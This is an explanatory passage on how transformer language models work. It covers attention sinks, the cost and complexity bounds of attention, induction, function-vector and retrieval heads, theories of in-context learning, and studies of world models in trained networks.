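Chedid interprets each weight as the probability that a given position is the source of the information needed for the query. Under certain assumptions, the head's output is then the estimate of that source's value with the lowest expected squared error. But this estimate is an average, which can be a poor basis for predicting the next token. The output (7.1, 2.6) matches neither "trophy" nor "suitcase", and a later layer still has to use it correctly.

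### Attention sinks

In many models, a large share of the attention goes to a few uninformative positions called attention sinks, usually the first token of the text, whatever it is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2024) showed that models depend on these positions. When models kept only the keys and values of the most recent tokens to save memory, prediction quality collapsed once the first tokens dropped out, even though those tokens were far away and often meaningless. Keeping the first four tokens along with the recent ones restored prediction quality.

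The most common explanation for attention sinks is that softmax weights must add up to one. When no token is relevant to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere, and putting it on a position whose value vector is close to zero barely changes the head's output. The first token works well for this because every later position can attend to it. Gu and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested the idea by training models of up to a billion parameters in which the attention weights did not have to add up to one, and no sinks appeared. Adler and colleagues also cite work that connects sinks to a few extremely large numbers in the hidden states, which stay nearly constant across texts and act as a fixed offset.

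In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero and colleagues (2025) argue that it is often useful for an attention head to do nothing because each attention step mixes information between positions. Over dozens of layers, this mixing could make the states too similar to tell apart, and attention sinks slow it down. This is compatible with the softmax explanation, which accounts for where the unused weight goes.

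Some developers have added another way for a head to output almost nothing. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models of 2025, each head has a learned number b that adds a term to the softmax denominator, so the weight on position i is e^sᵢ divided by e^b + Σ e^sⱼ. If all the scores s are far below b, the weights add up to almost zero.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Every attention head in every layer computes a score for each pair of a token and an earlier one. A text of n tokens has about n²/2 such pairs, which is 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and five billion for 100,000. Computation in the feed-forward blocks grows only in proportion to n, so attention accounts for most of the computation in long texts. FlashAttention, a widely used method, saves memory and time by never storing the whole table of scores, but it still computes every score.

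Sparse attention skips most pairs of tokens. In Olmo 3, three out of four layers let each position attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens, and the remaining layers cover the whole text. In DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), a small scoring step ranks all earlier tokens by content, and full attention then runs only on the top 2,048. The scoring step still covers every pair, but uses much less computation for each.

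Linear attention changes the formula. It replaces e^(q·k) with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a fixed function applied to each vector separately. The weighted sum can then be regrouped, leaving out the division that normalises it:

Σⱼ (φ(q)·φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ = φ(q) · Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)ᵀvⱼ

The sum on the right does not involve the query, so the network can keep it as a table of fixed size and update it once per token. The total computation grows in proportion to n, and memory does not grow. State space models such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size summary forward. But a table or summary of fixed size can't hold every detail of an ever longer text, so these models tend to be worse at recalling an exact name or number from far back.

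Hybrids keep some full attention for this reason. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, both from 2025, have three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, and Qwen3.5 (2026) kept that ratio. The Chinese developer MiniMax used a hybrid for its M1 model but returned to full attention in every layer for M2, later in 2025, reporting that hybrids had fallen behind on multi-step reasoning at larger scale.

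### Does exact attention need quadratic time?

These variants all compute something other than the original formula. In *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023), Alman and Song studied whether an algorithm could compute the formula itself much faster, for vectors whose length grows like log n. They showed that if the numbers in the queries, keys and values are all below roughly √(log n), an algorithm can approximate attention very accurately in almost linear time. They also showed that if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) holds and the numbers reach that size, no algorithm can do so in time n^1.99, or any other fixed power of n below 2. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted SETH in October 2026.

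SETH concerns logical formulas made of clauses such as "x₁ or y₁". Under SETH, finding an assignment of true and false that satisfies every clause takes nearly as long as trying all the assignments, once the clauses are allowed to be long enough. SETH is usually linked to attention through the orthogonal vectors problem, the problem of deciding whether two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones contain a pair, one from each list, with dot product zero. Checking every pair takes about n² steps.

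*Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) gives a small example of how a formula becomes such lists. The clauses are "x₁ or y₁", "not x₁ or y₂" and "x₂ or not y₁". The reduction splits the variables into the x's and the y's, and turns each assignment to one half into a vector with a 1 for every clause it leaves unsatisfied and a 0 for every clause it satisfies. Setting x₁ false and x₂ true gives (1, 0, 0), and setting y₁ true and y₂ false gives (0, 1, 1). Their dot product is zero, so each clause is satisfied by at least one of the two assignments, and together they satisfy the formula. A formula with m variables yields two lists of 2^(m/2) vectors each. An algorithm that solved orthogonal vectors in time n^1.9 would therefore decide the formula in about 2^(0.95m) time, which SETH rules out.

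Attention can in turn solve orthogonal vectors, because a sharp enough softmax finds the best match. Huang and Chen (2026) do this with a single attention computation in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*. They use the keys as values and multiply all the scores by a number β. The dot product of a query with its output is a weighted average of that query's original scores, and it falls short of the highest one by at most (ln n)/β, where n is the number of keys. With a million keys, β = 28 keeps the error below one half. If the scores are whole numbers, rounding gives the exact maximum. Flipping the signs of the keys makes zero the highest possible score, so the same method can find a dot product of zero.

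The refutation breaks the first link in this chain. As stated, Alman and Song's lower bound no longer establishes anything, because its assumption is false. Their fast algorithm never needed that assumption. But "the fact that ETH and SETH fail doesn't mean their implications are false", as Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). ETH is the weaker, original form of the hypothesis. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast one for formulas, but the reverse does not follow. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) reports that nobody knows how to turn the new algorithms into one that breaks the orthogonal vectors conjecture. This conjecture holds that no algorithm beats n² by a fixed power once the length of the vectors is a large enough multiple of log n.

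Several lower bounds for attention follow directly from that conjecture. *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) cited SETH but derived its bounds through orthogonal vectors. Huang and Chen's reduction shows that, if the conjecture is true, computing attention requires near-quadratic time whenever the vector length grows with n, however slowly. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) extends the argument to replacements such as Mamba. It shows that, if another conjecture from the same field is true, no model that runs in much less than quadratic time can perform certain document-similarity tasks that a transformer can.

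Support for the conjecture is weaker than it was before October. The main support now is that decades of work have produced only slight improvements on checking every pair. That record deserves some caution, because the 3SUM problem (do any three numbers in a list add up to zero?) had a similar one until an algorithm beat it that month. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* derives the hardness of orthogonal vectors from a different hypothesis, but only for somewhat longer vectors than the conjecture covers. Chukhin proves without any hypothesis that circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers need nearly n² gates to solve the problem. However, such circuits are far weaker than ordinary computers and cannot efficiently tell whether a long string has an odd number of ones.

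In a real model, the vector length stays fixed as texts get longer, and faster algorithms exist for this case. Huang and Chen give one that runs in nearly linear time for vectors of length two or three and in roughly n^(4/3) time for length four. The exponent is 2 − 2/(k + 1), where k is half the vector length, rounded down. At a vector length of 128, the exponent is 1.97, which would make the computation about 1.5 times faster for a million tokens, but overheads that grow with the vector length would almost certainly cancel the gain.

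## How attention heads combine to copy, retrieve and learn from the prompt

A single attention head can only fetch information that earlier layers have placed in the hidden states. Two heads in different layers can do more because the later one can use the earlier one's output. Researchers understand one such combination, the induction circuit, in detail. It continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text and is one of the simplest ways for a language model to learn from its prompt.

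### The induction circuit

Suppose a children's story introduces a character called Professor Teapot. A page later the text reaches "Professor" again, and the next word is probably "Teapot". If each word is one token, the circuit makes this prediction in two steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Teapot" attends to the position just before it. It adds to the hidden state at "Teapot" the information that "Professor" came before.
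2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Professor" has a query that matches keys containing "preceded by Professor". It therefore attends to "Teapot", copies that token's identity and raises its score as the next token.

In general, after A B … A, the circuit promotes B.

One layer is not enough for this kind of copying, because the first-layer key at "Teapot" depends only on that token and its position, so nothing connects it to "Professor". A first-layer head at the second "Professor" could match the first "Professor" instead, but the causal mask keeps later words out of the state there, so the head could not copy "Teapot" from it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reduces the circuit to three numbers in a simplified two-layer transformer. The first sets how strongly each position attends to the one before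 it, the second how strongly the final position attends to the match, and the third how strongly the model outputs what it finds there.

A table of word-pair frequencies from the training data would give "Teapot" almost no probability after "Professor". GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion pairs, most of which make no sense. The induction circuit works even if the pair never appeared in training, because it compares the current token with a record of the token before each earlier position, and this comparison works the same way for any token. Researchers therefore test for induction heads by giving the model a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy. The sequence almost certainly never occurred in training, so a model that correctly predicts the second half must be using the first.

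### Why induction heads form suddenly

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. Models of very different sizes ended up with about the same difference, but models with one layer did not show this jump.

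The formation of induction heads and the sudden improvement in in-context learning could share a cause, such as the network learning to combine layers in general. To test this, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key could blend in the key of the previous token, which meant the model no longer had to learn the first half of the circuit. One-layer models then showed the sudden improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier. Removing induction heads from small trained models also greatly reduced in-context learning, and eliminated almost all of it in those without feed-forward blocks.

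The evidence for large models was weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and relied mainly on the timing, with as few as 15 saved versions per model. In one large model, they did find induction heads that matched by meaning as well as by exact token. One attended to the corresponding word while the model translated a sentence. Another worked on lists such as "June grape: 1, blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the same type. These examples make a broader role plausible, but they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

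Later work made the timing predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training tokens N at which induction heads appear:

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

B is the number of text chunks in each weight update, and C is the length of each chunk in tokens. With 1,024 chunks of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 820 million tokens. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference. The heads were stronger when more chunks contained repeated word pairs, and they did not form when chunks had 16 tokens or fewer.

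Repetition is common enough to explain why training favours the circuit. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31.7% of tokens in its training data completed a pair that had already occurred in the same chunk.

The abruptness may come from softmax. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analysed a one-layer network that learns only the previous-token step. With little data, the best solution spreads attention almost evenly. As the data increase, a separate solution that attends to the previous token improves and eventually overtakes it, so the best solution changes abruptly. With linear attention, the previous-token pattern develops gradually. This theory covers half the circuit in a very simple network, so it is only a candidate explanation for the abruptness in language models.

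### Heads that carry the task

Copying cannot explain every case of learning from a prompt. The prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" does not contain the answer, "Cairo", so the model has to infer the task from the examples and retrieve the capital from its weights.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry information about the task. They gave a model many prompts with examples of one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and recorded each head's average output at the last position. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they selected the ten that did most to restore the right answer across tasks. The sum of these ten heads' average outputs for a task is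 that task's function vector.

Adding this vector to a hidden state about a third of the way up the network made the model perform the task with no examples. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2 model, counting only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued 'The word "x", means', it gave the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it. The same vector leads to different answers for different words, so it can't just contain the answer, and it seems to set off a computation in later layers.

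*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) shows that a function vector can supply a rule to Gemma 2-2B, but the model still needs other heads to apply it. The task was to continue an abstract pattern, ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. The vector raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%. When the experimenters also switched off nine heads that retrieve the item to be repeated, accuracy fell to 13%.

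The method does not work in every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports function vectors in Qwen3 models, mainly at the colon just before an answer, but finds that they did not make Gemma 3 perform the tasks. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) identifies some task-sensitive heads in Pythia models that work against the correct answer.

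### Which heads matter more?

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Switching off either kind reduced accuracy on tasks specified by ten examples. But function-vector heads also tend to have fairly high induction scores, so some heads serve both functions. In models above a billion parameters, switching off induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as switching off random heads. Switching off function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot.

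Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from the use of different measures. In most of the larger models, induction heads had more effect than function-vector heads on the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, although the difference shrank with model size. Function-vector heads had more effect on accuracy when the prompt included examples. Copying helps predict the many repeated names and phrases in a long text, but a list of countries and capitals requires a new answer each time.

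The importance of induction heads also depends on the task. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to predict artificial token sequences from patterns in the prompt. Removing the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

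Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads behave like induction heads early in training and change later, but never the reverse. They suggested that induction, the simpler mechanism, might help models develop the function-vector mechanism. Şahin and colleagues tested whether this first step is necessary. They trained a model with a billion parameters but left out the loss on every token that an induction head could predict. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than a normally trained model's. But on 34 tasks whose answers the model has to produce itself, it scored 19.5%, almost the same as the normal model's 20.6%. When none of the examples in the prompt had the same answer as the question being tested, it scored 22.1% and the normal model only 15.1%, so part of the normal model's earlier score had come from copying answers.

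Function-vector heads still developed in this model, and it learned these tasks at about the same time as the normal model. Some weak induction heads remained, so the experiment doesn't prove that induction heads are unnecessary. But it shows that a model can learn tasks from examples without the sudden jump that Olsson and colleagues observed.

A model's architecture can affect how much it relies on induction heads and function-vector heads. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) studied models that run the same block of layers several times or grow by duplicating layers during training. These models relied more on induction heads than standard models did, even for tasks specified by examples in the prompt, though function-vector heads remained important.

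### Retrieval heads

To answer a question about a long document, a model may have to copy a phrase that doesn't appear in the question. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that do this. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text, such as one naming a sandwich in Dolores Park as San Francisco's best sunny-day activity, and asked the model about it. When the model wrote a token from the hidden sentence, they checked whether each head's largest attention weight was on that token. They counted a head as a retrieval head if this happened for at least 10% of the sentence's tokens, on average, over about 600 tests. Only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified. Fine-tuned versions of a model used largely the same retrieval heads as the base model.

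The score only measures where a head attends, so Wu and colleagues also masked the heads. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads lowered every model's score at finding the hidden sentence to below 50%, while masking random heads lowered it much less. The models still wrote fluently but made things up, for example recommending the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the sandwich. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered the score by up to 23.1%.

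Masking these heads also worsened chain-of-thought answers, in which the model writes intermediate steps, but had little effect when the model answered directly. Wu and colleagues explain that each written step has to refer back to the question and to earlier steps, and the masked model often missed information in the question. The comparison is imperfect because a model that answers hard arithmetic problems directly probably gets few right and so has little accuracy to lose.

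In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in several languages. Masking 25 retrieval heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model lowered its accuracy on reasoning tests by 19.5 points on average. They also identified heads that attend to a word in one language while the model writes its equivalent in another. Masking 25 of these lowered accuracy by 37.3 points, even though the tests involved no translation. Written reasoning therefore depends on other attention heads as well as those that copy exact tokens.

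A fixed list of retrieval heads also misses much of the retrieval activity. Lin, Li and colleagues recorded which heads were retrieving at each token (*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, 2026). In Llama 3.1 of the same size, about 13 of the 1,024 heads were active at a time, but 238 were active at least once. On average, only 28% of the heads active at either of two consecutive tokens were active at both.

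Masking the heads active at each token destroyed recall, while masking the same number from the fixed list did much less harm. The method partly explains this difference, because Lin and colleagues first let the model choose a token and then masked exactly the heads that had pointed to it. But when they masked 20 such heads, accuracy fell from 100% to zero even though other heads began retrieving in their place.

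### Two theories of in-context learning

Circuits describe the parts of a network. Two broader theories describe what learning from a prompt amounts to.

According to the Bayesian theory, which Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021, the model uses the prompt to infer which of many possible tasks or sources it comes from. Take the prompt "France: Paris, Turkey: Ankara, Australia:". The first pair fits both "capital" and "largest city", but Turkey's largest city is Istanbul, so the second pair favours "capital" and the answer "Canberra". In symbols, with a sum over possible tasks:

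p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) · p(task | prompt)

If the training data are a mixture of tasks, the true next-token probabilities have exactly this form, so a model with the lowest possible loss must match them, whatever computation it uses. This argument is the theory's main support, but its main limit is that it describes only the model's output, not the mechanism that produces it. A model can also have a low average loss and still predict rare kinds of text poorly, and bare lists of examples may be rare in training data.

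Some evidence fits the idea that examples help a model locate a task it already knows. Examples with shuffled answers still show what kind of answer to give, even though the pairings are wrong. In experiments by Todd and colleagues, GPT-J got 39.1% of answers right with such examples, compared with 5.5% with no examples.

In simple cases, researchers can connect the Bayesian description to a circuit. Aoyama and colleagues describe an experiment by Edelman and colleagues that used sequences built from a few symbols, in which each symbol depends on the one before and the probabilities change from sequence to sequence. During training, the models first gave every symbol equal probability, then used how often each symbol had occurred, and finally used how often each symbol had followed the current one. Induction heads can make this last kind of prediction by attending equally to every symbol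 that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current symbol. If B followed A three times and C followed it once, this gives B a probability of about three quarters after A, which is close to the best Bayesian prediction for these sequences.

The other theory holds that attention layers carry out something like gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. The argument starts from a simple calculation. Suppose the examples are pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and we fit a linear rule y = w·x by gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors. Starting from w = 0, one step of size η gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new x is

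w·x = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

This is linear attention, with x as the query, the xᵢ as keys and the yᵢ as values. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, the prediction for x = 3 is 0.2 · (2·3 + 4·6) = 6, which fits the pattern y = 2x.

The calculation shows that attention can implement a step of gradient descent, but a trained language model may do something else. Kapl and colleagues, including Johannes von Oswald, who helped develop the theory, describe the supporting evidence as coming from "restricted regression settings". Language models use softmax attention, feed-forward blocks and word tokens. Different learning methods can also give the same predictions. The theory is therefore well supported for some small models trained on numerical problems, but much less so for a chatbot that picks up a task from three examples. The two theories can also both be right about the same model, since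 gradient descent may be one of several procedures that approximate Bayesian inference.

### General rules and narrow ones

Base models develop these heads through next-token training alone, and the induction rule applies even to token pairs that never occurred in training. This refutes the claim that such training can only produce a table of word frequencies.

The same rule can cause wrong predictions. The first book in the Harry Potter series mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice in its opening before it mentions "Mrs Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that a model became worse at predicting "Potter" there once induction heads had formed, because it now predicted "Dursley" again. The matching rule does not depend on whether the story has moved on to someone else. Function vectors are more abstract, since one vector can turn many different words into their opposites, but most of the tasks Todd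 and colleagues tested need only a short answer, such as a capital city or a past tense.

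## What the trained network represents: word statistics, rules and models of the world

An induction head can continue a list of chess moves by copying from an earlier game, but this helps little in a position that has never occurred before. A predictor that tracked the pieces could still give most of its probability to legal moves. Researchers say that such a predictor has a world model, meaning that its hidden states contain information about the situation the text describes, which the predictor updates and uses to predict. The rival view is that networks learn only which tokens tend to occur together. The two are hard to distinguish using ordinary text because nobody can write down the full situation a web page describes. Most experiments therefore use small transformers and an artificial process that the experimenters know completely.

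### A board game learned from lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who owns which square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million such lists from games of random legal moves. Each playable square was one token, and nothing in the data described the board or the rules. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was 0.02%.

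They then trained small two-layer networks, called probes, to read each square from the hidden states. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Simpler linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white, and linear probes then got 99.6% of squares right. This labelling suits the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players.

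Interventions showed that the network uses this information. Li and colleagues adjusted the hidden states until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one disc, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network could not have memorised which moves follow these boards, because no training game contains them. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by simply adding a vector at each layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that all of them learned the board's layout.

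In the second half of a game, the network seems to use a simpler rule as well as its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that such a rule may be enough once few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions at this stage, which suggests that the network was also using it.

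The AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models, and connected this with understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts the connection if "understanding" means using a representation within a particular domain. But a network that reasons well with a model it already has may still lack a way to acquire another, so the Othello result provides little evidence about learning new domains.

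### Beliefs about a hidden process

A list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, but the first half of a detective novel is consistent with several culprits. The best predictor of such a text assigns a probability to each possibility and updates these probabilities with every token. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats three steps: write 0, write 1, write a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next. If the observer sees 10 instead, the 0 is equally likely to be the random bit, in which case the next token is 0, or the fixed 0, in which case the next token is 1. In both cases, 0 and 1 are equally likely as the next token. But the token after that is certain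 to be 0 if the observer saw 01, and has a ¾ probability of being 1 if the observer saw 10.

In general, let η be the list of probabilities over the hidden states of the process. Let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process in state i writes x and moves to state j. After token x, the new belief state is

η′ = η·T(x) / (sum of the entries of η·T(x))

A network trained to predict the next token could treat 01 and 10 as the same without making its very next prediction any worse. But it needs the distinction to predict later tokens, so the best predictor has to represent the two differently.

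Shai and colleagues tested this on two processes. In one, with three hidden states and three tokens, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern disappeared. The other process generates two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. Many of its belief states therefore share the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. For distances between next-token probabilities, R² was only 0.31.

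The processes had only three to five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network carries out the update rule. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) comes closer to real language, using a hidden variable with eight values that influences otherwise natural-looking text. The hidden states of a model trained on this text contained a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs. One control model matched these beliefs poorly, though it predicted the variable's current value better than chance.

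### Addition by trigonometry

A network can also learn a general rule for a task with no changing situation to track. In 2023, Neel Nanda and another group of colleagues studied addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it eventually got the others right. Memorising answers could not explain this, so they worked out its method from the weights and hidden states.

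The network places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, a number a becomes the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa). The network then combines the two numbers using a standard identity, with a similar one for the sine:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

The score for each possible answer c is roughly a sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)) over a few frequencies. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With only the frequency k = 1, an answer that is off by one would still score 0.998, but using several frequencies widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones.

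The network memorised the training sums first and got new ones right only much later. Accuracy on new sums rose abruptly, but measurements inside the network showed that the trigonometric method had been developing gradually. This is clear evidence that lowering the loss can produce an algorithm. However, the conditions favoured this outcome, because the network had a single task, it trained on the same few thousand sums thousands of times, and training penalised large weights, which discourages memorising.

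### Good directions from a poor map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that legal next moves are weak evidence of a world model. They use a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that always gives every column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

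Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same street corner and have the same destination can be continued with the same directions. A model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both routes, and the compression score measures how reliably it does.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each text gave an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as N, NW or E. Some models trained on shortest routes and others on random walks. Almost all predicted moves were legal, and the shortest-route model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But its compression score was 0.10 out of 1, and detours made it fail. The random-walk model did better but still scored only 0.50. The researchers drew the street map implied by its routes,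 found streets with impossible directions, and concluded that the map was far from the real one.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the hidden states of the random-walk model and found a much better map than its routes suggested. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could detect this from the hidden states at least 90% of the time. They then edited the hidden states to move the taxi's represented position to a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the model chose the move that led to the destination from the new position, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. The model also represents the direction of the destination. When they removed this information, its moves stayed legal but it rarely reached distant destinations.

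Most of the bad moves occurred because the model represented the taxi's position incorrectly. In the test used to reconstruct the map, trips had a median distance of 32 moves, while training trips began about nine moves from the destination. The model also represents more than 4,500 intersections mostly within 244 dimensions, so their vectors overlap. Late in a long trip, the signal for the true position can become so weak that another intersection interferes, and the model then picks a move that is legal somewhere else. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of trips with only legal moves from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. That score is still well below 1, so the model was unreliable even though it had a good map.

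For the shortest-route model, both studies found serious problems:

| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compression score (Vafa and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid trips when a random legal move replaces 10% of moves (Vafa and colleagues) | 8% | 100% |
| The same, with 75% of moves replaced (Vafa and colleagues) | 0% | 74% |
| Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy (Beckmann and colleagues) | 12.7% | 99.6% |
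| Correct next intersection read from hidden states (Beckmann and colleagues) | 23.5% | 89.2% |

The random-walk model was larger and had more data, but this does not seem to be the main reason for the difference. A model of the same size trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes also had a poor map. Random walks cover side streets and wrong turns that efficient routes avoid. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a model trained on random games passed their tests and one trained on championship games failed. That comparison is less clear because the championship set was more than a hundred times smaller.

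They also tested large language models on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating of three people, but its compression score was 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed.

### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force

A network may also predict well using different rules from the ones experimenters have in mind. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 20 billion tokens of simulated orbits, and it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet and used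 software to find a formula that fitted its outputs. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. None resembled Newton's law, although a comparison model given the true positions, velocities and masses did recover it.

However, the test is hard because a record of a planet's positions contains little information about its mass. The gravitational force on the planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass has almost no effect on the orbit.

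*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to tokenization. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, and its token vectors only roughly reflected the order of the bins. Liu and colleagues gave their networks coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. When the networks could use 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² = 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the networks could use only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

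A short calculation helps to explain this. If a planet is at r₁ and then r₂, motion in a straight line would take it to 2r₂ − r₁. Gravity adds a correction:

r₃ ≈ 2r₂ − r₁ + a·Δt²

Here a is the acceleration, or force per unit of mass, and Δt is the time between positions. A network that has only two positions must work out a. A network that has a hundred positions can fit an ellipse, which gave more accurate predictions because it was less sensitive to noise. Lower error therefore favoured Kepler's description over Newton's. This evidence about language models is indirect because the networks minimised squared error on numbers rather than cross-entropy on tokens, and because Liu and colleagues used probes without interventions.

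In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned sequence models to output the board in Othello. The predicted board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different moves later, so an ideal predictor would distinguish them, but real models can get a low loss without always doing so.

### Facts that work in one direction

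Language models can also store a fact in a form that lets them answer some questions about it but not others. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models did no better than chance. The researchers called this the reversal curse. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

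The training objective probably explains this. The sentence about Hawthorne trains the model to predict the title after the name, but not the name after the title. The problem affects facts stored in the weights. If the sentence is in the prompt, attention can retrieve the name or the title, and models usually answer both questions.

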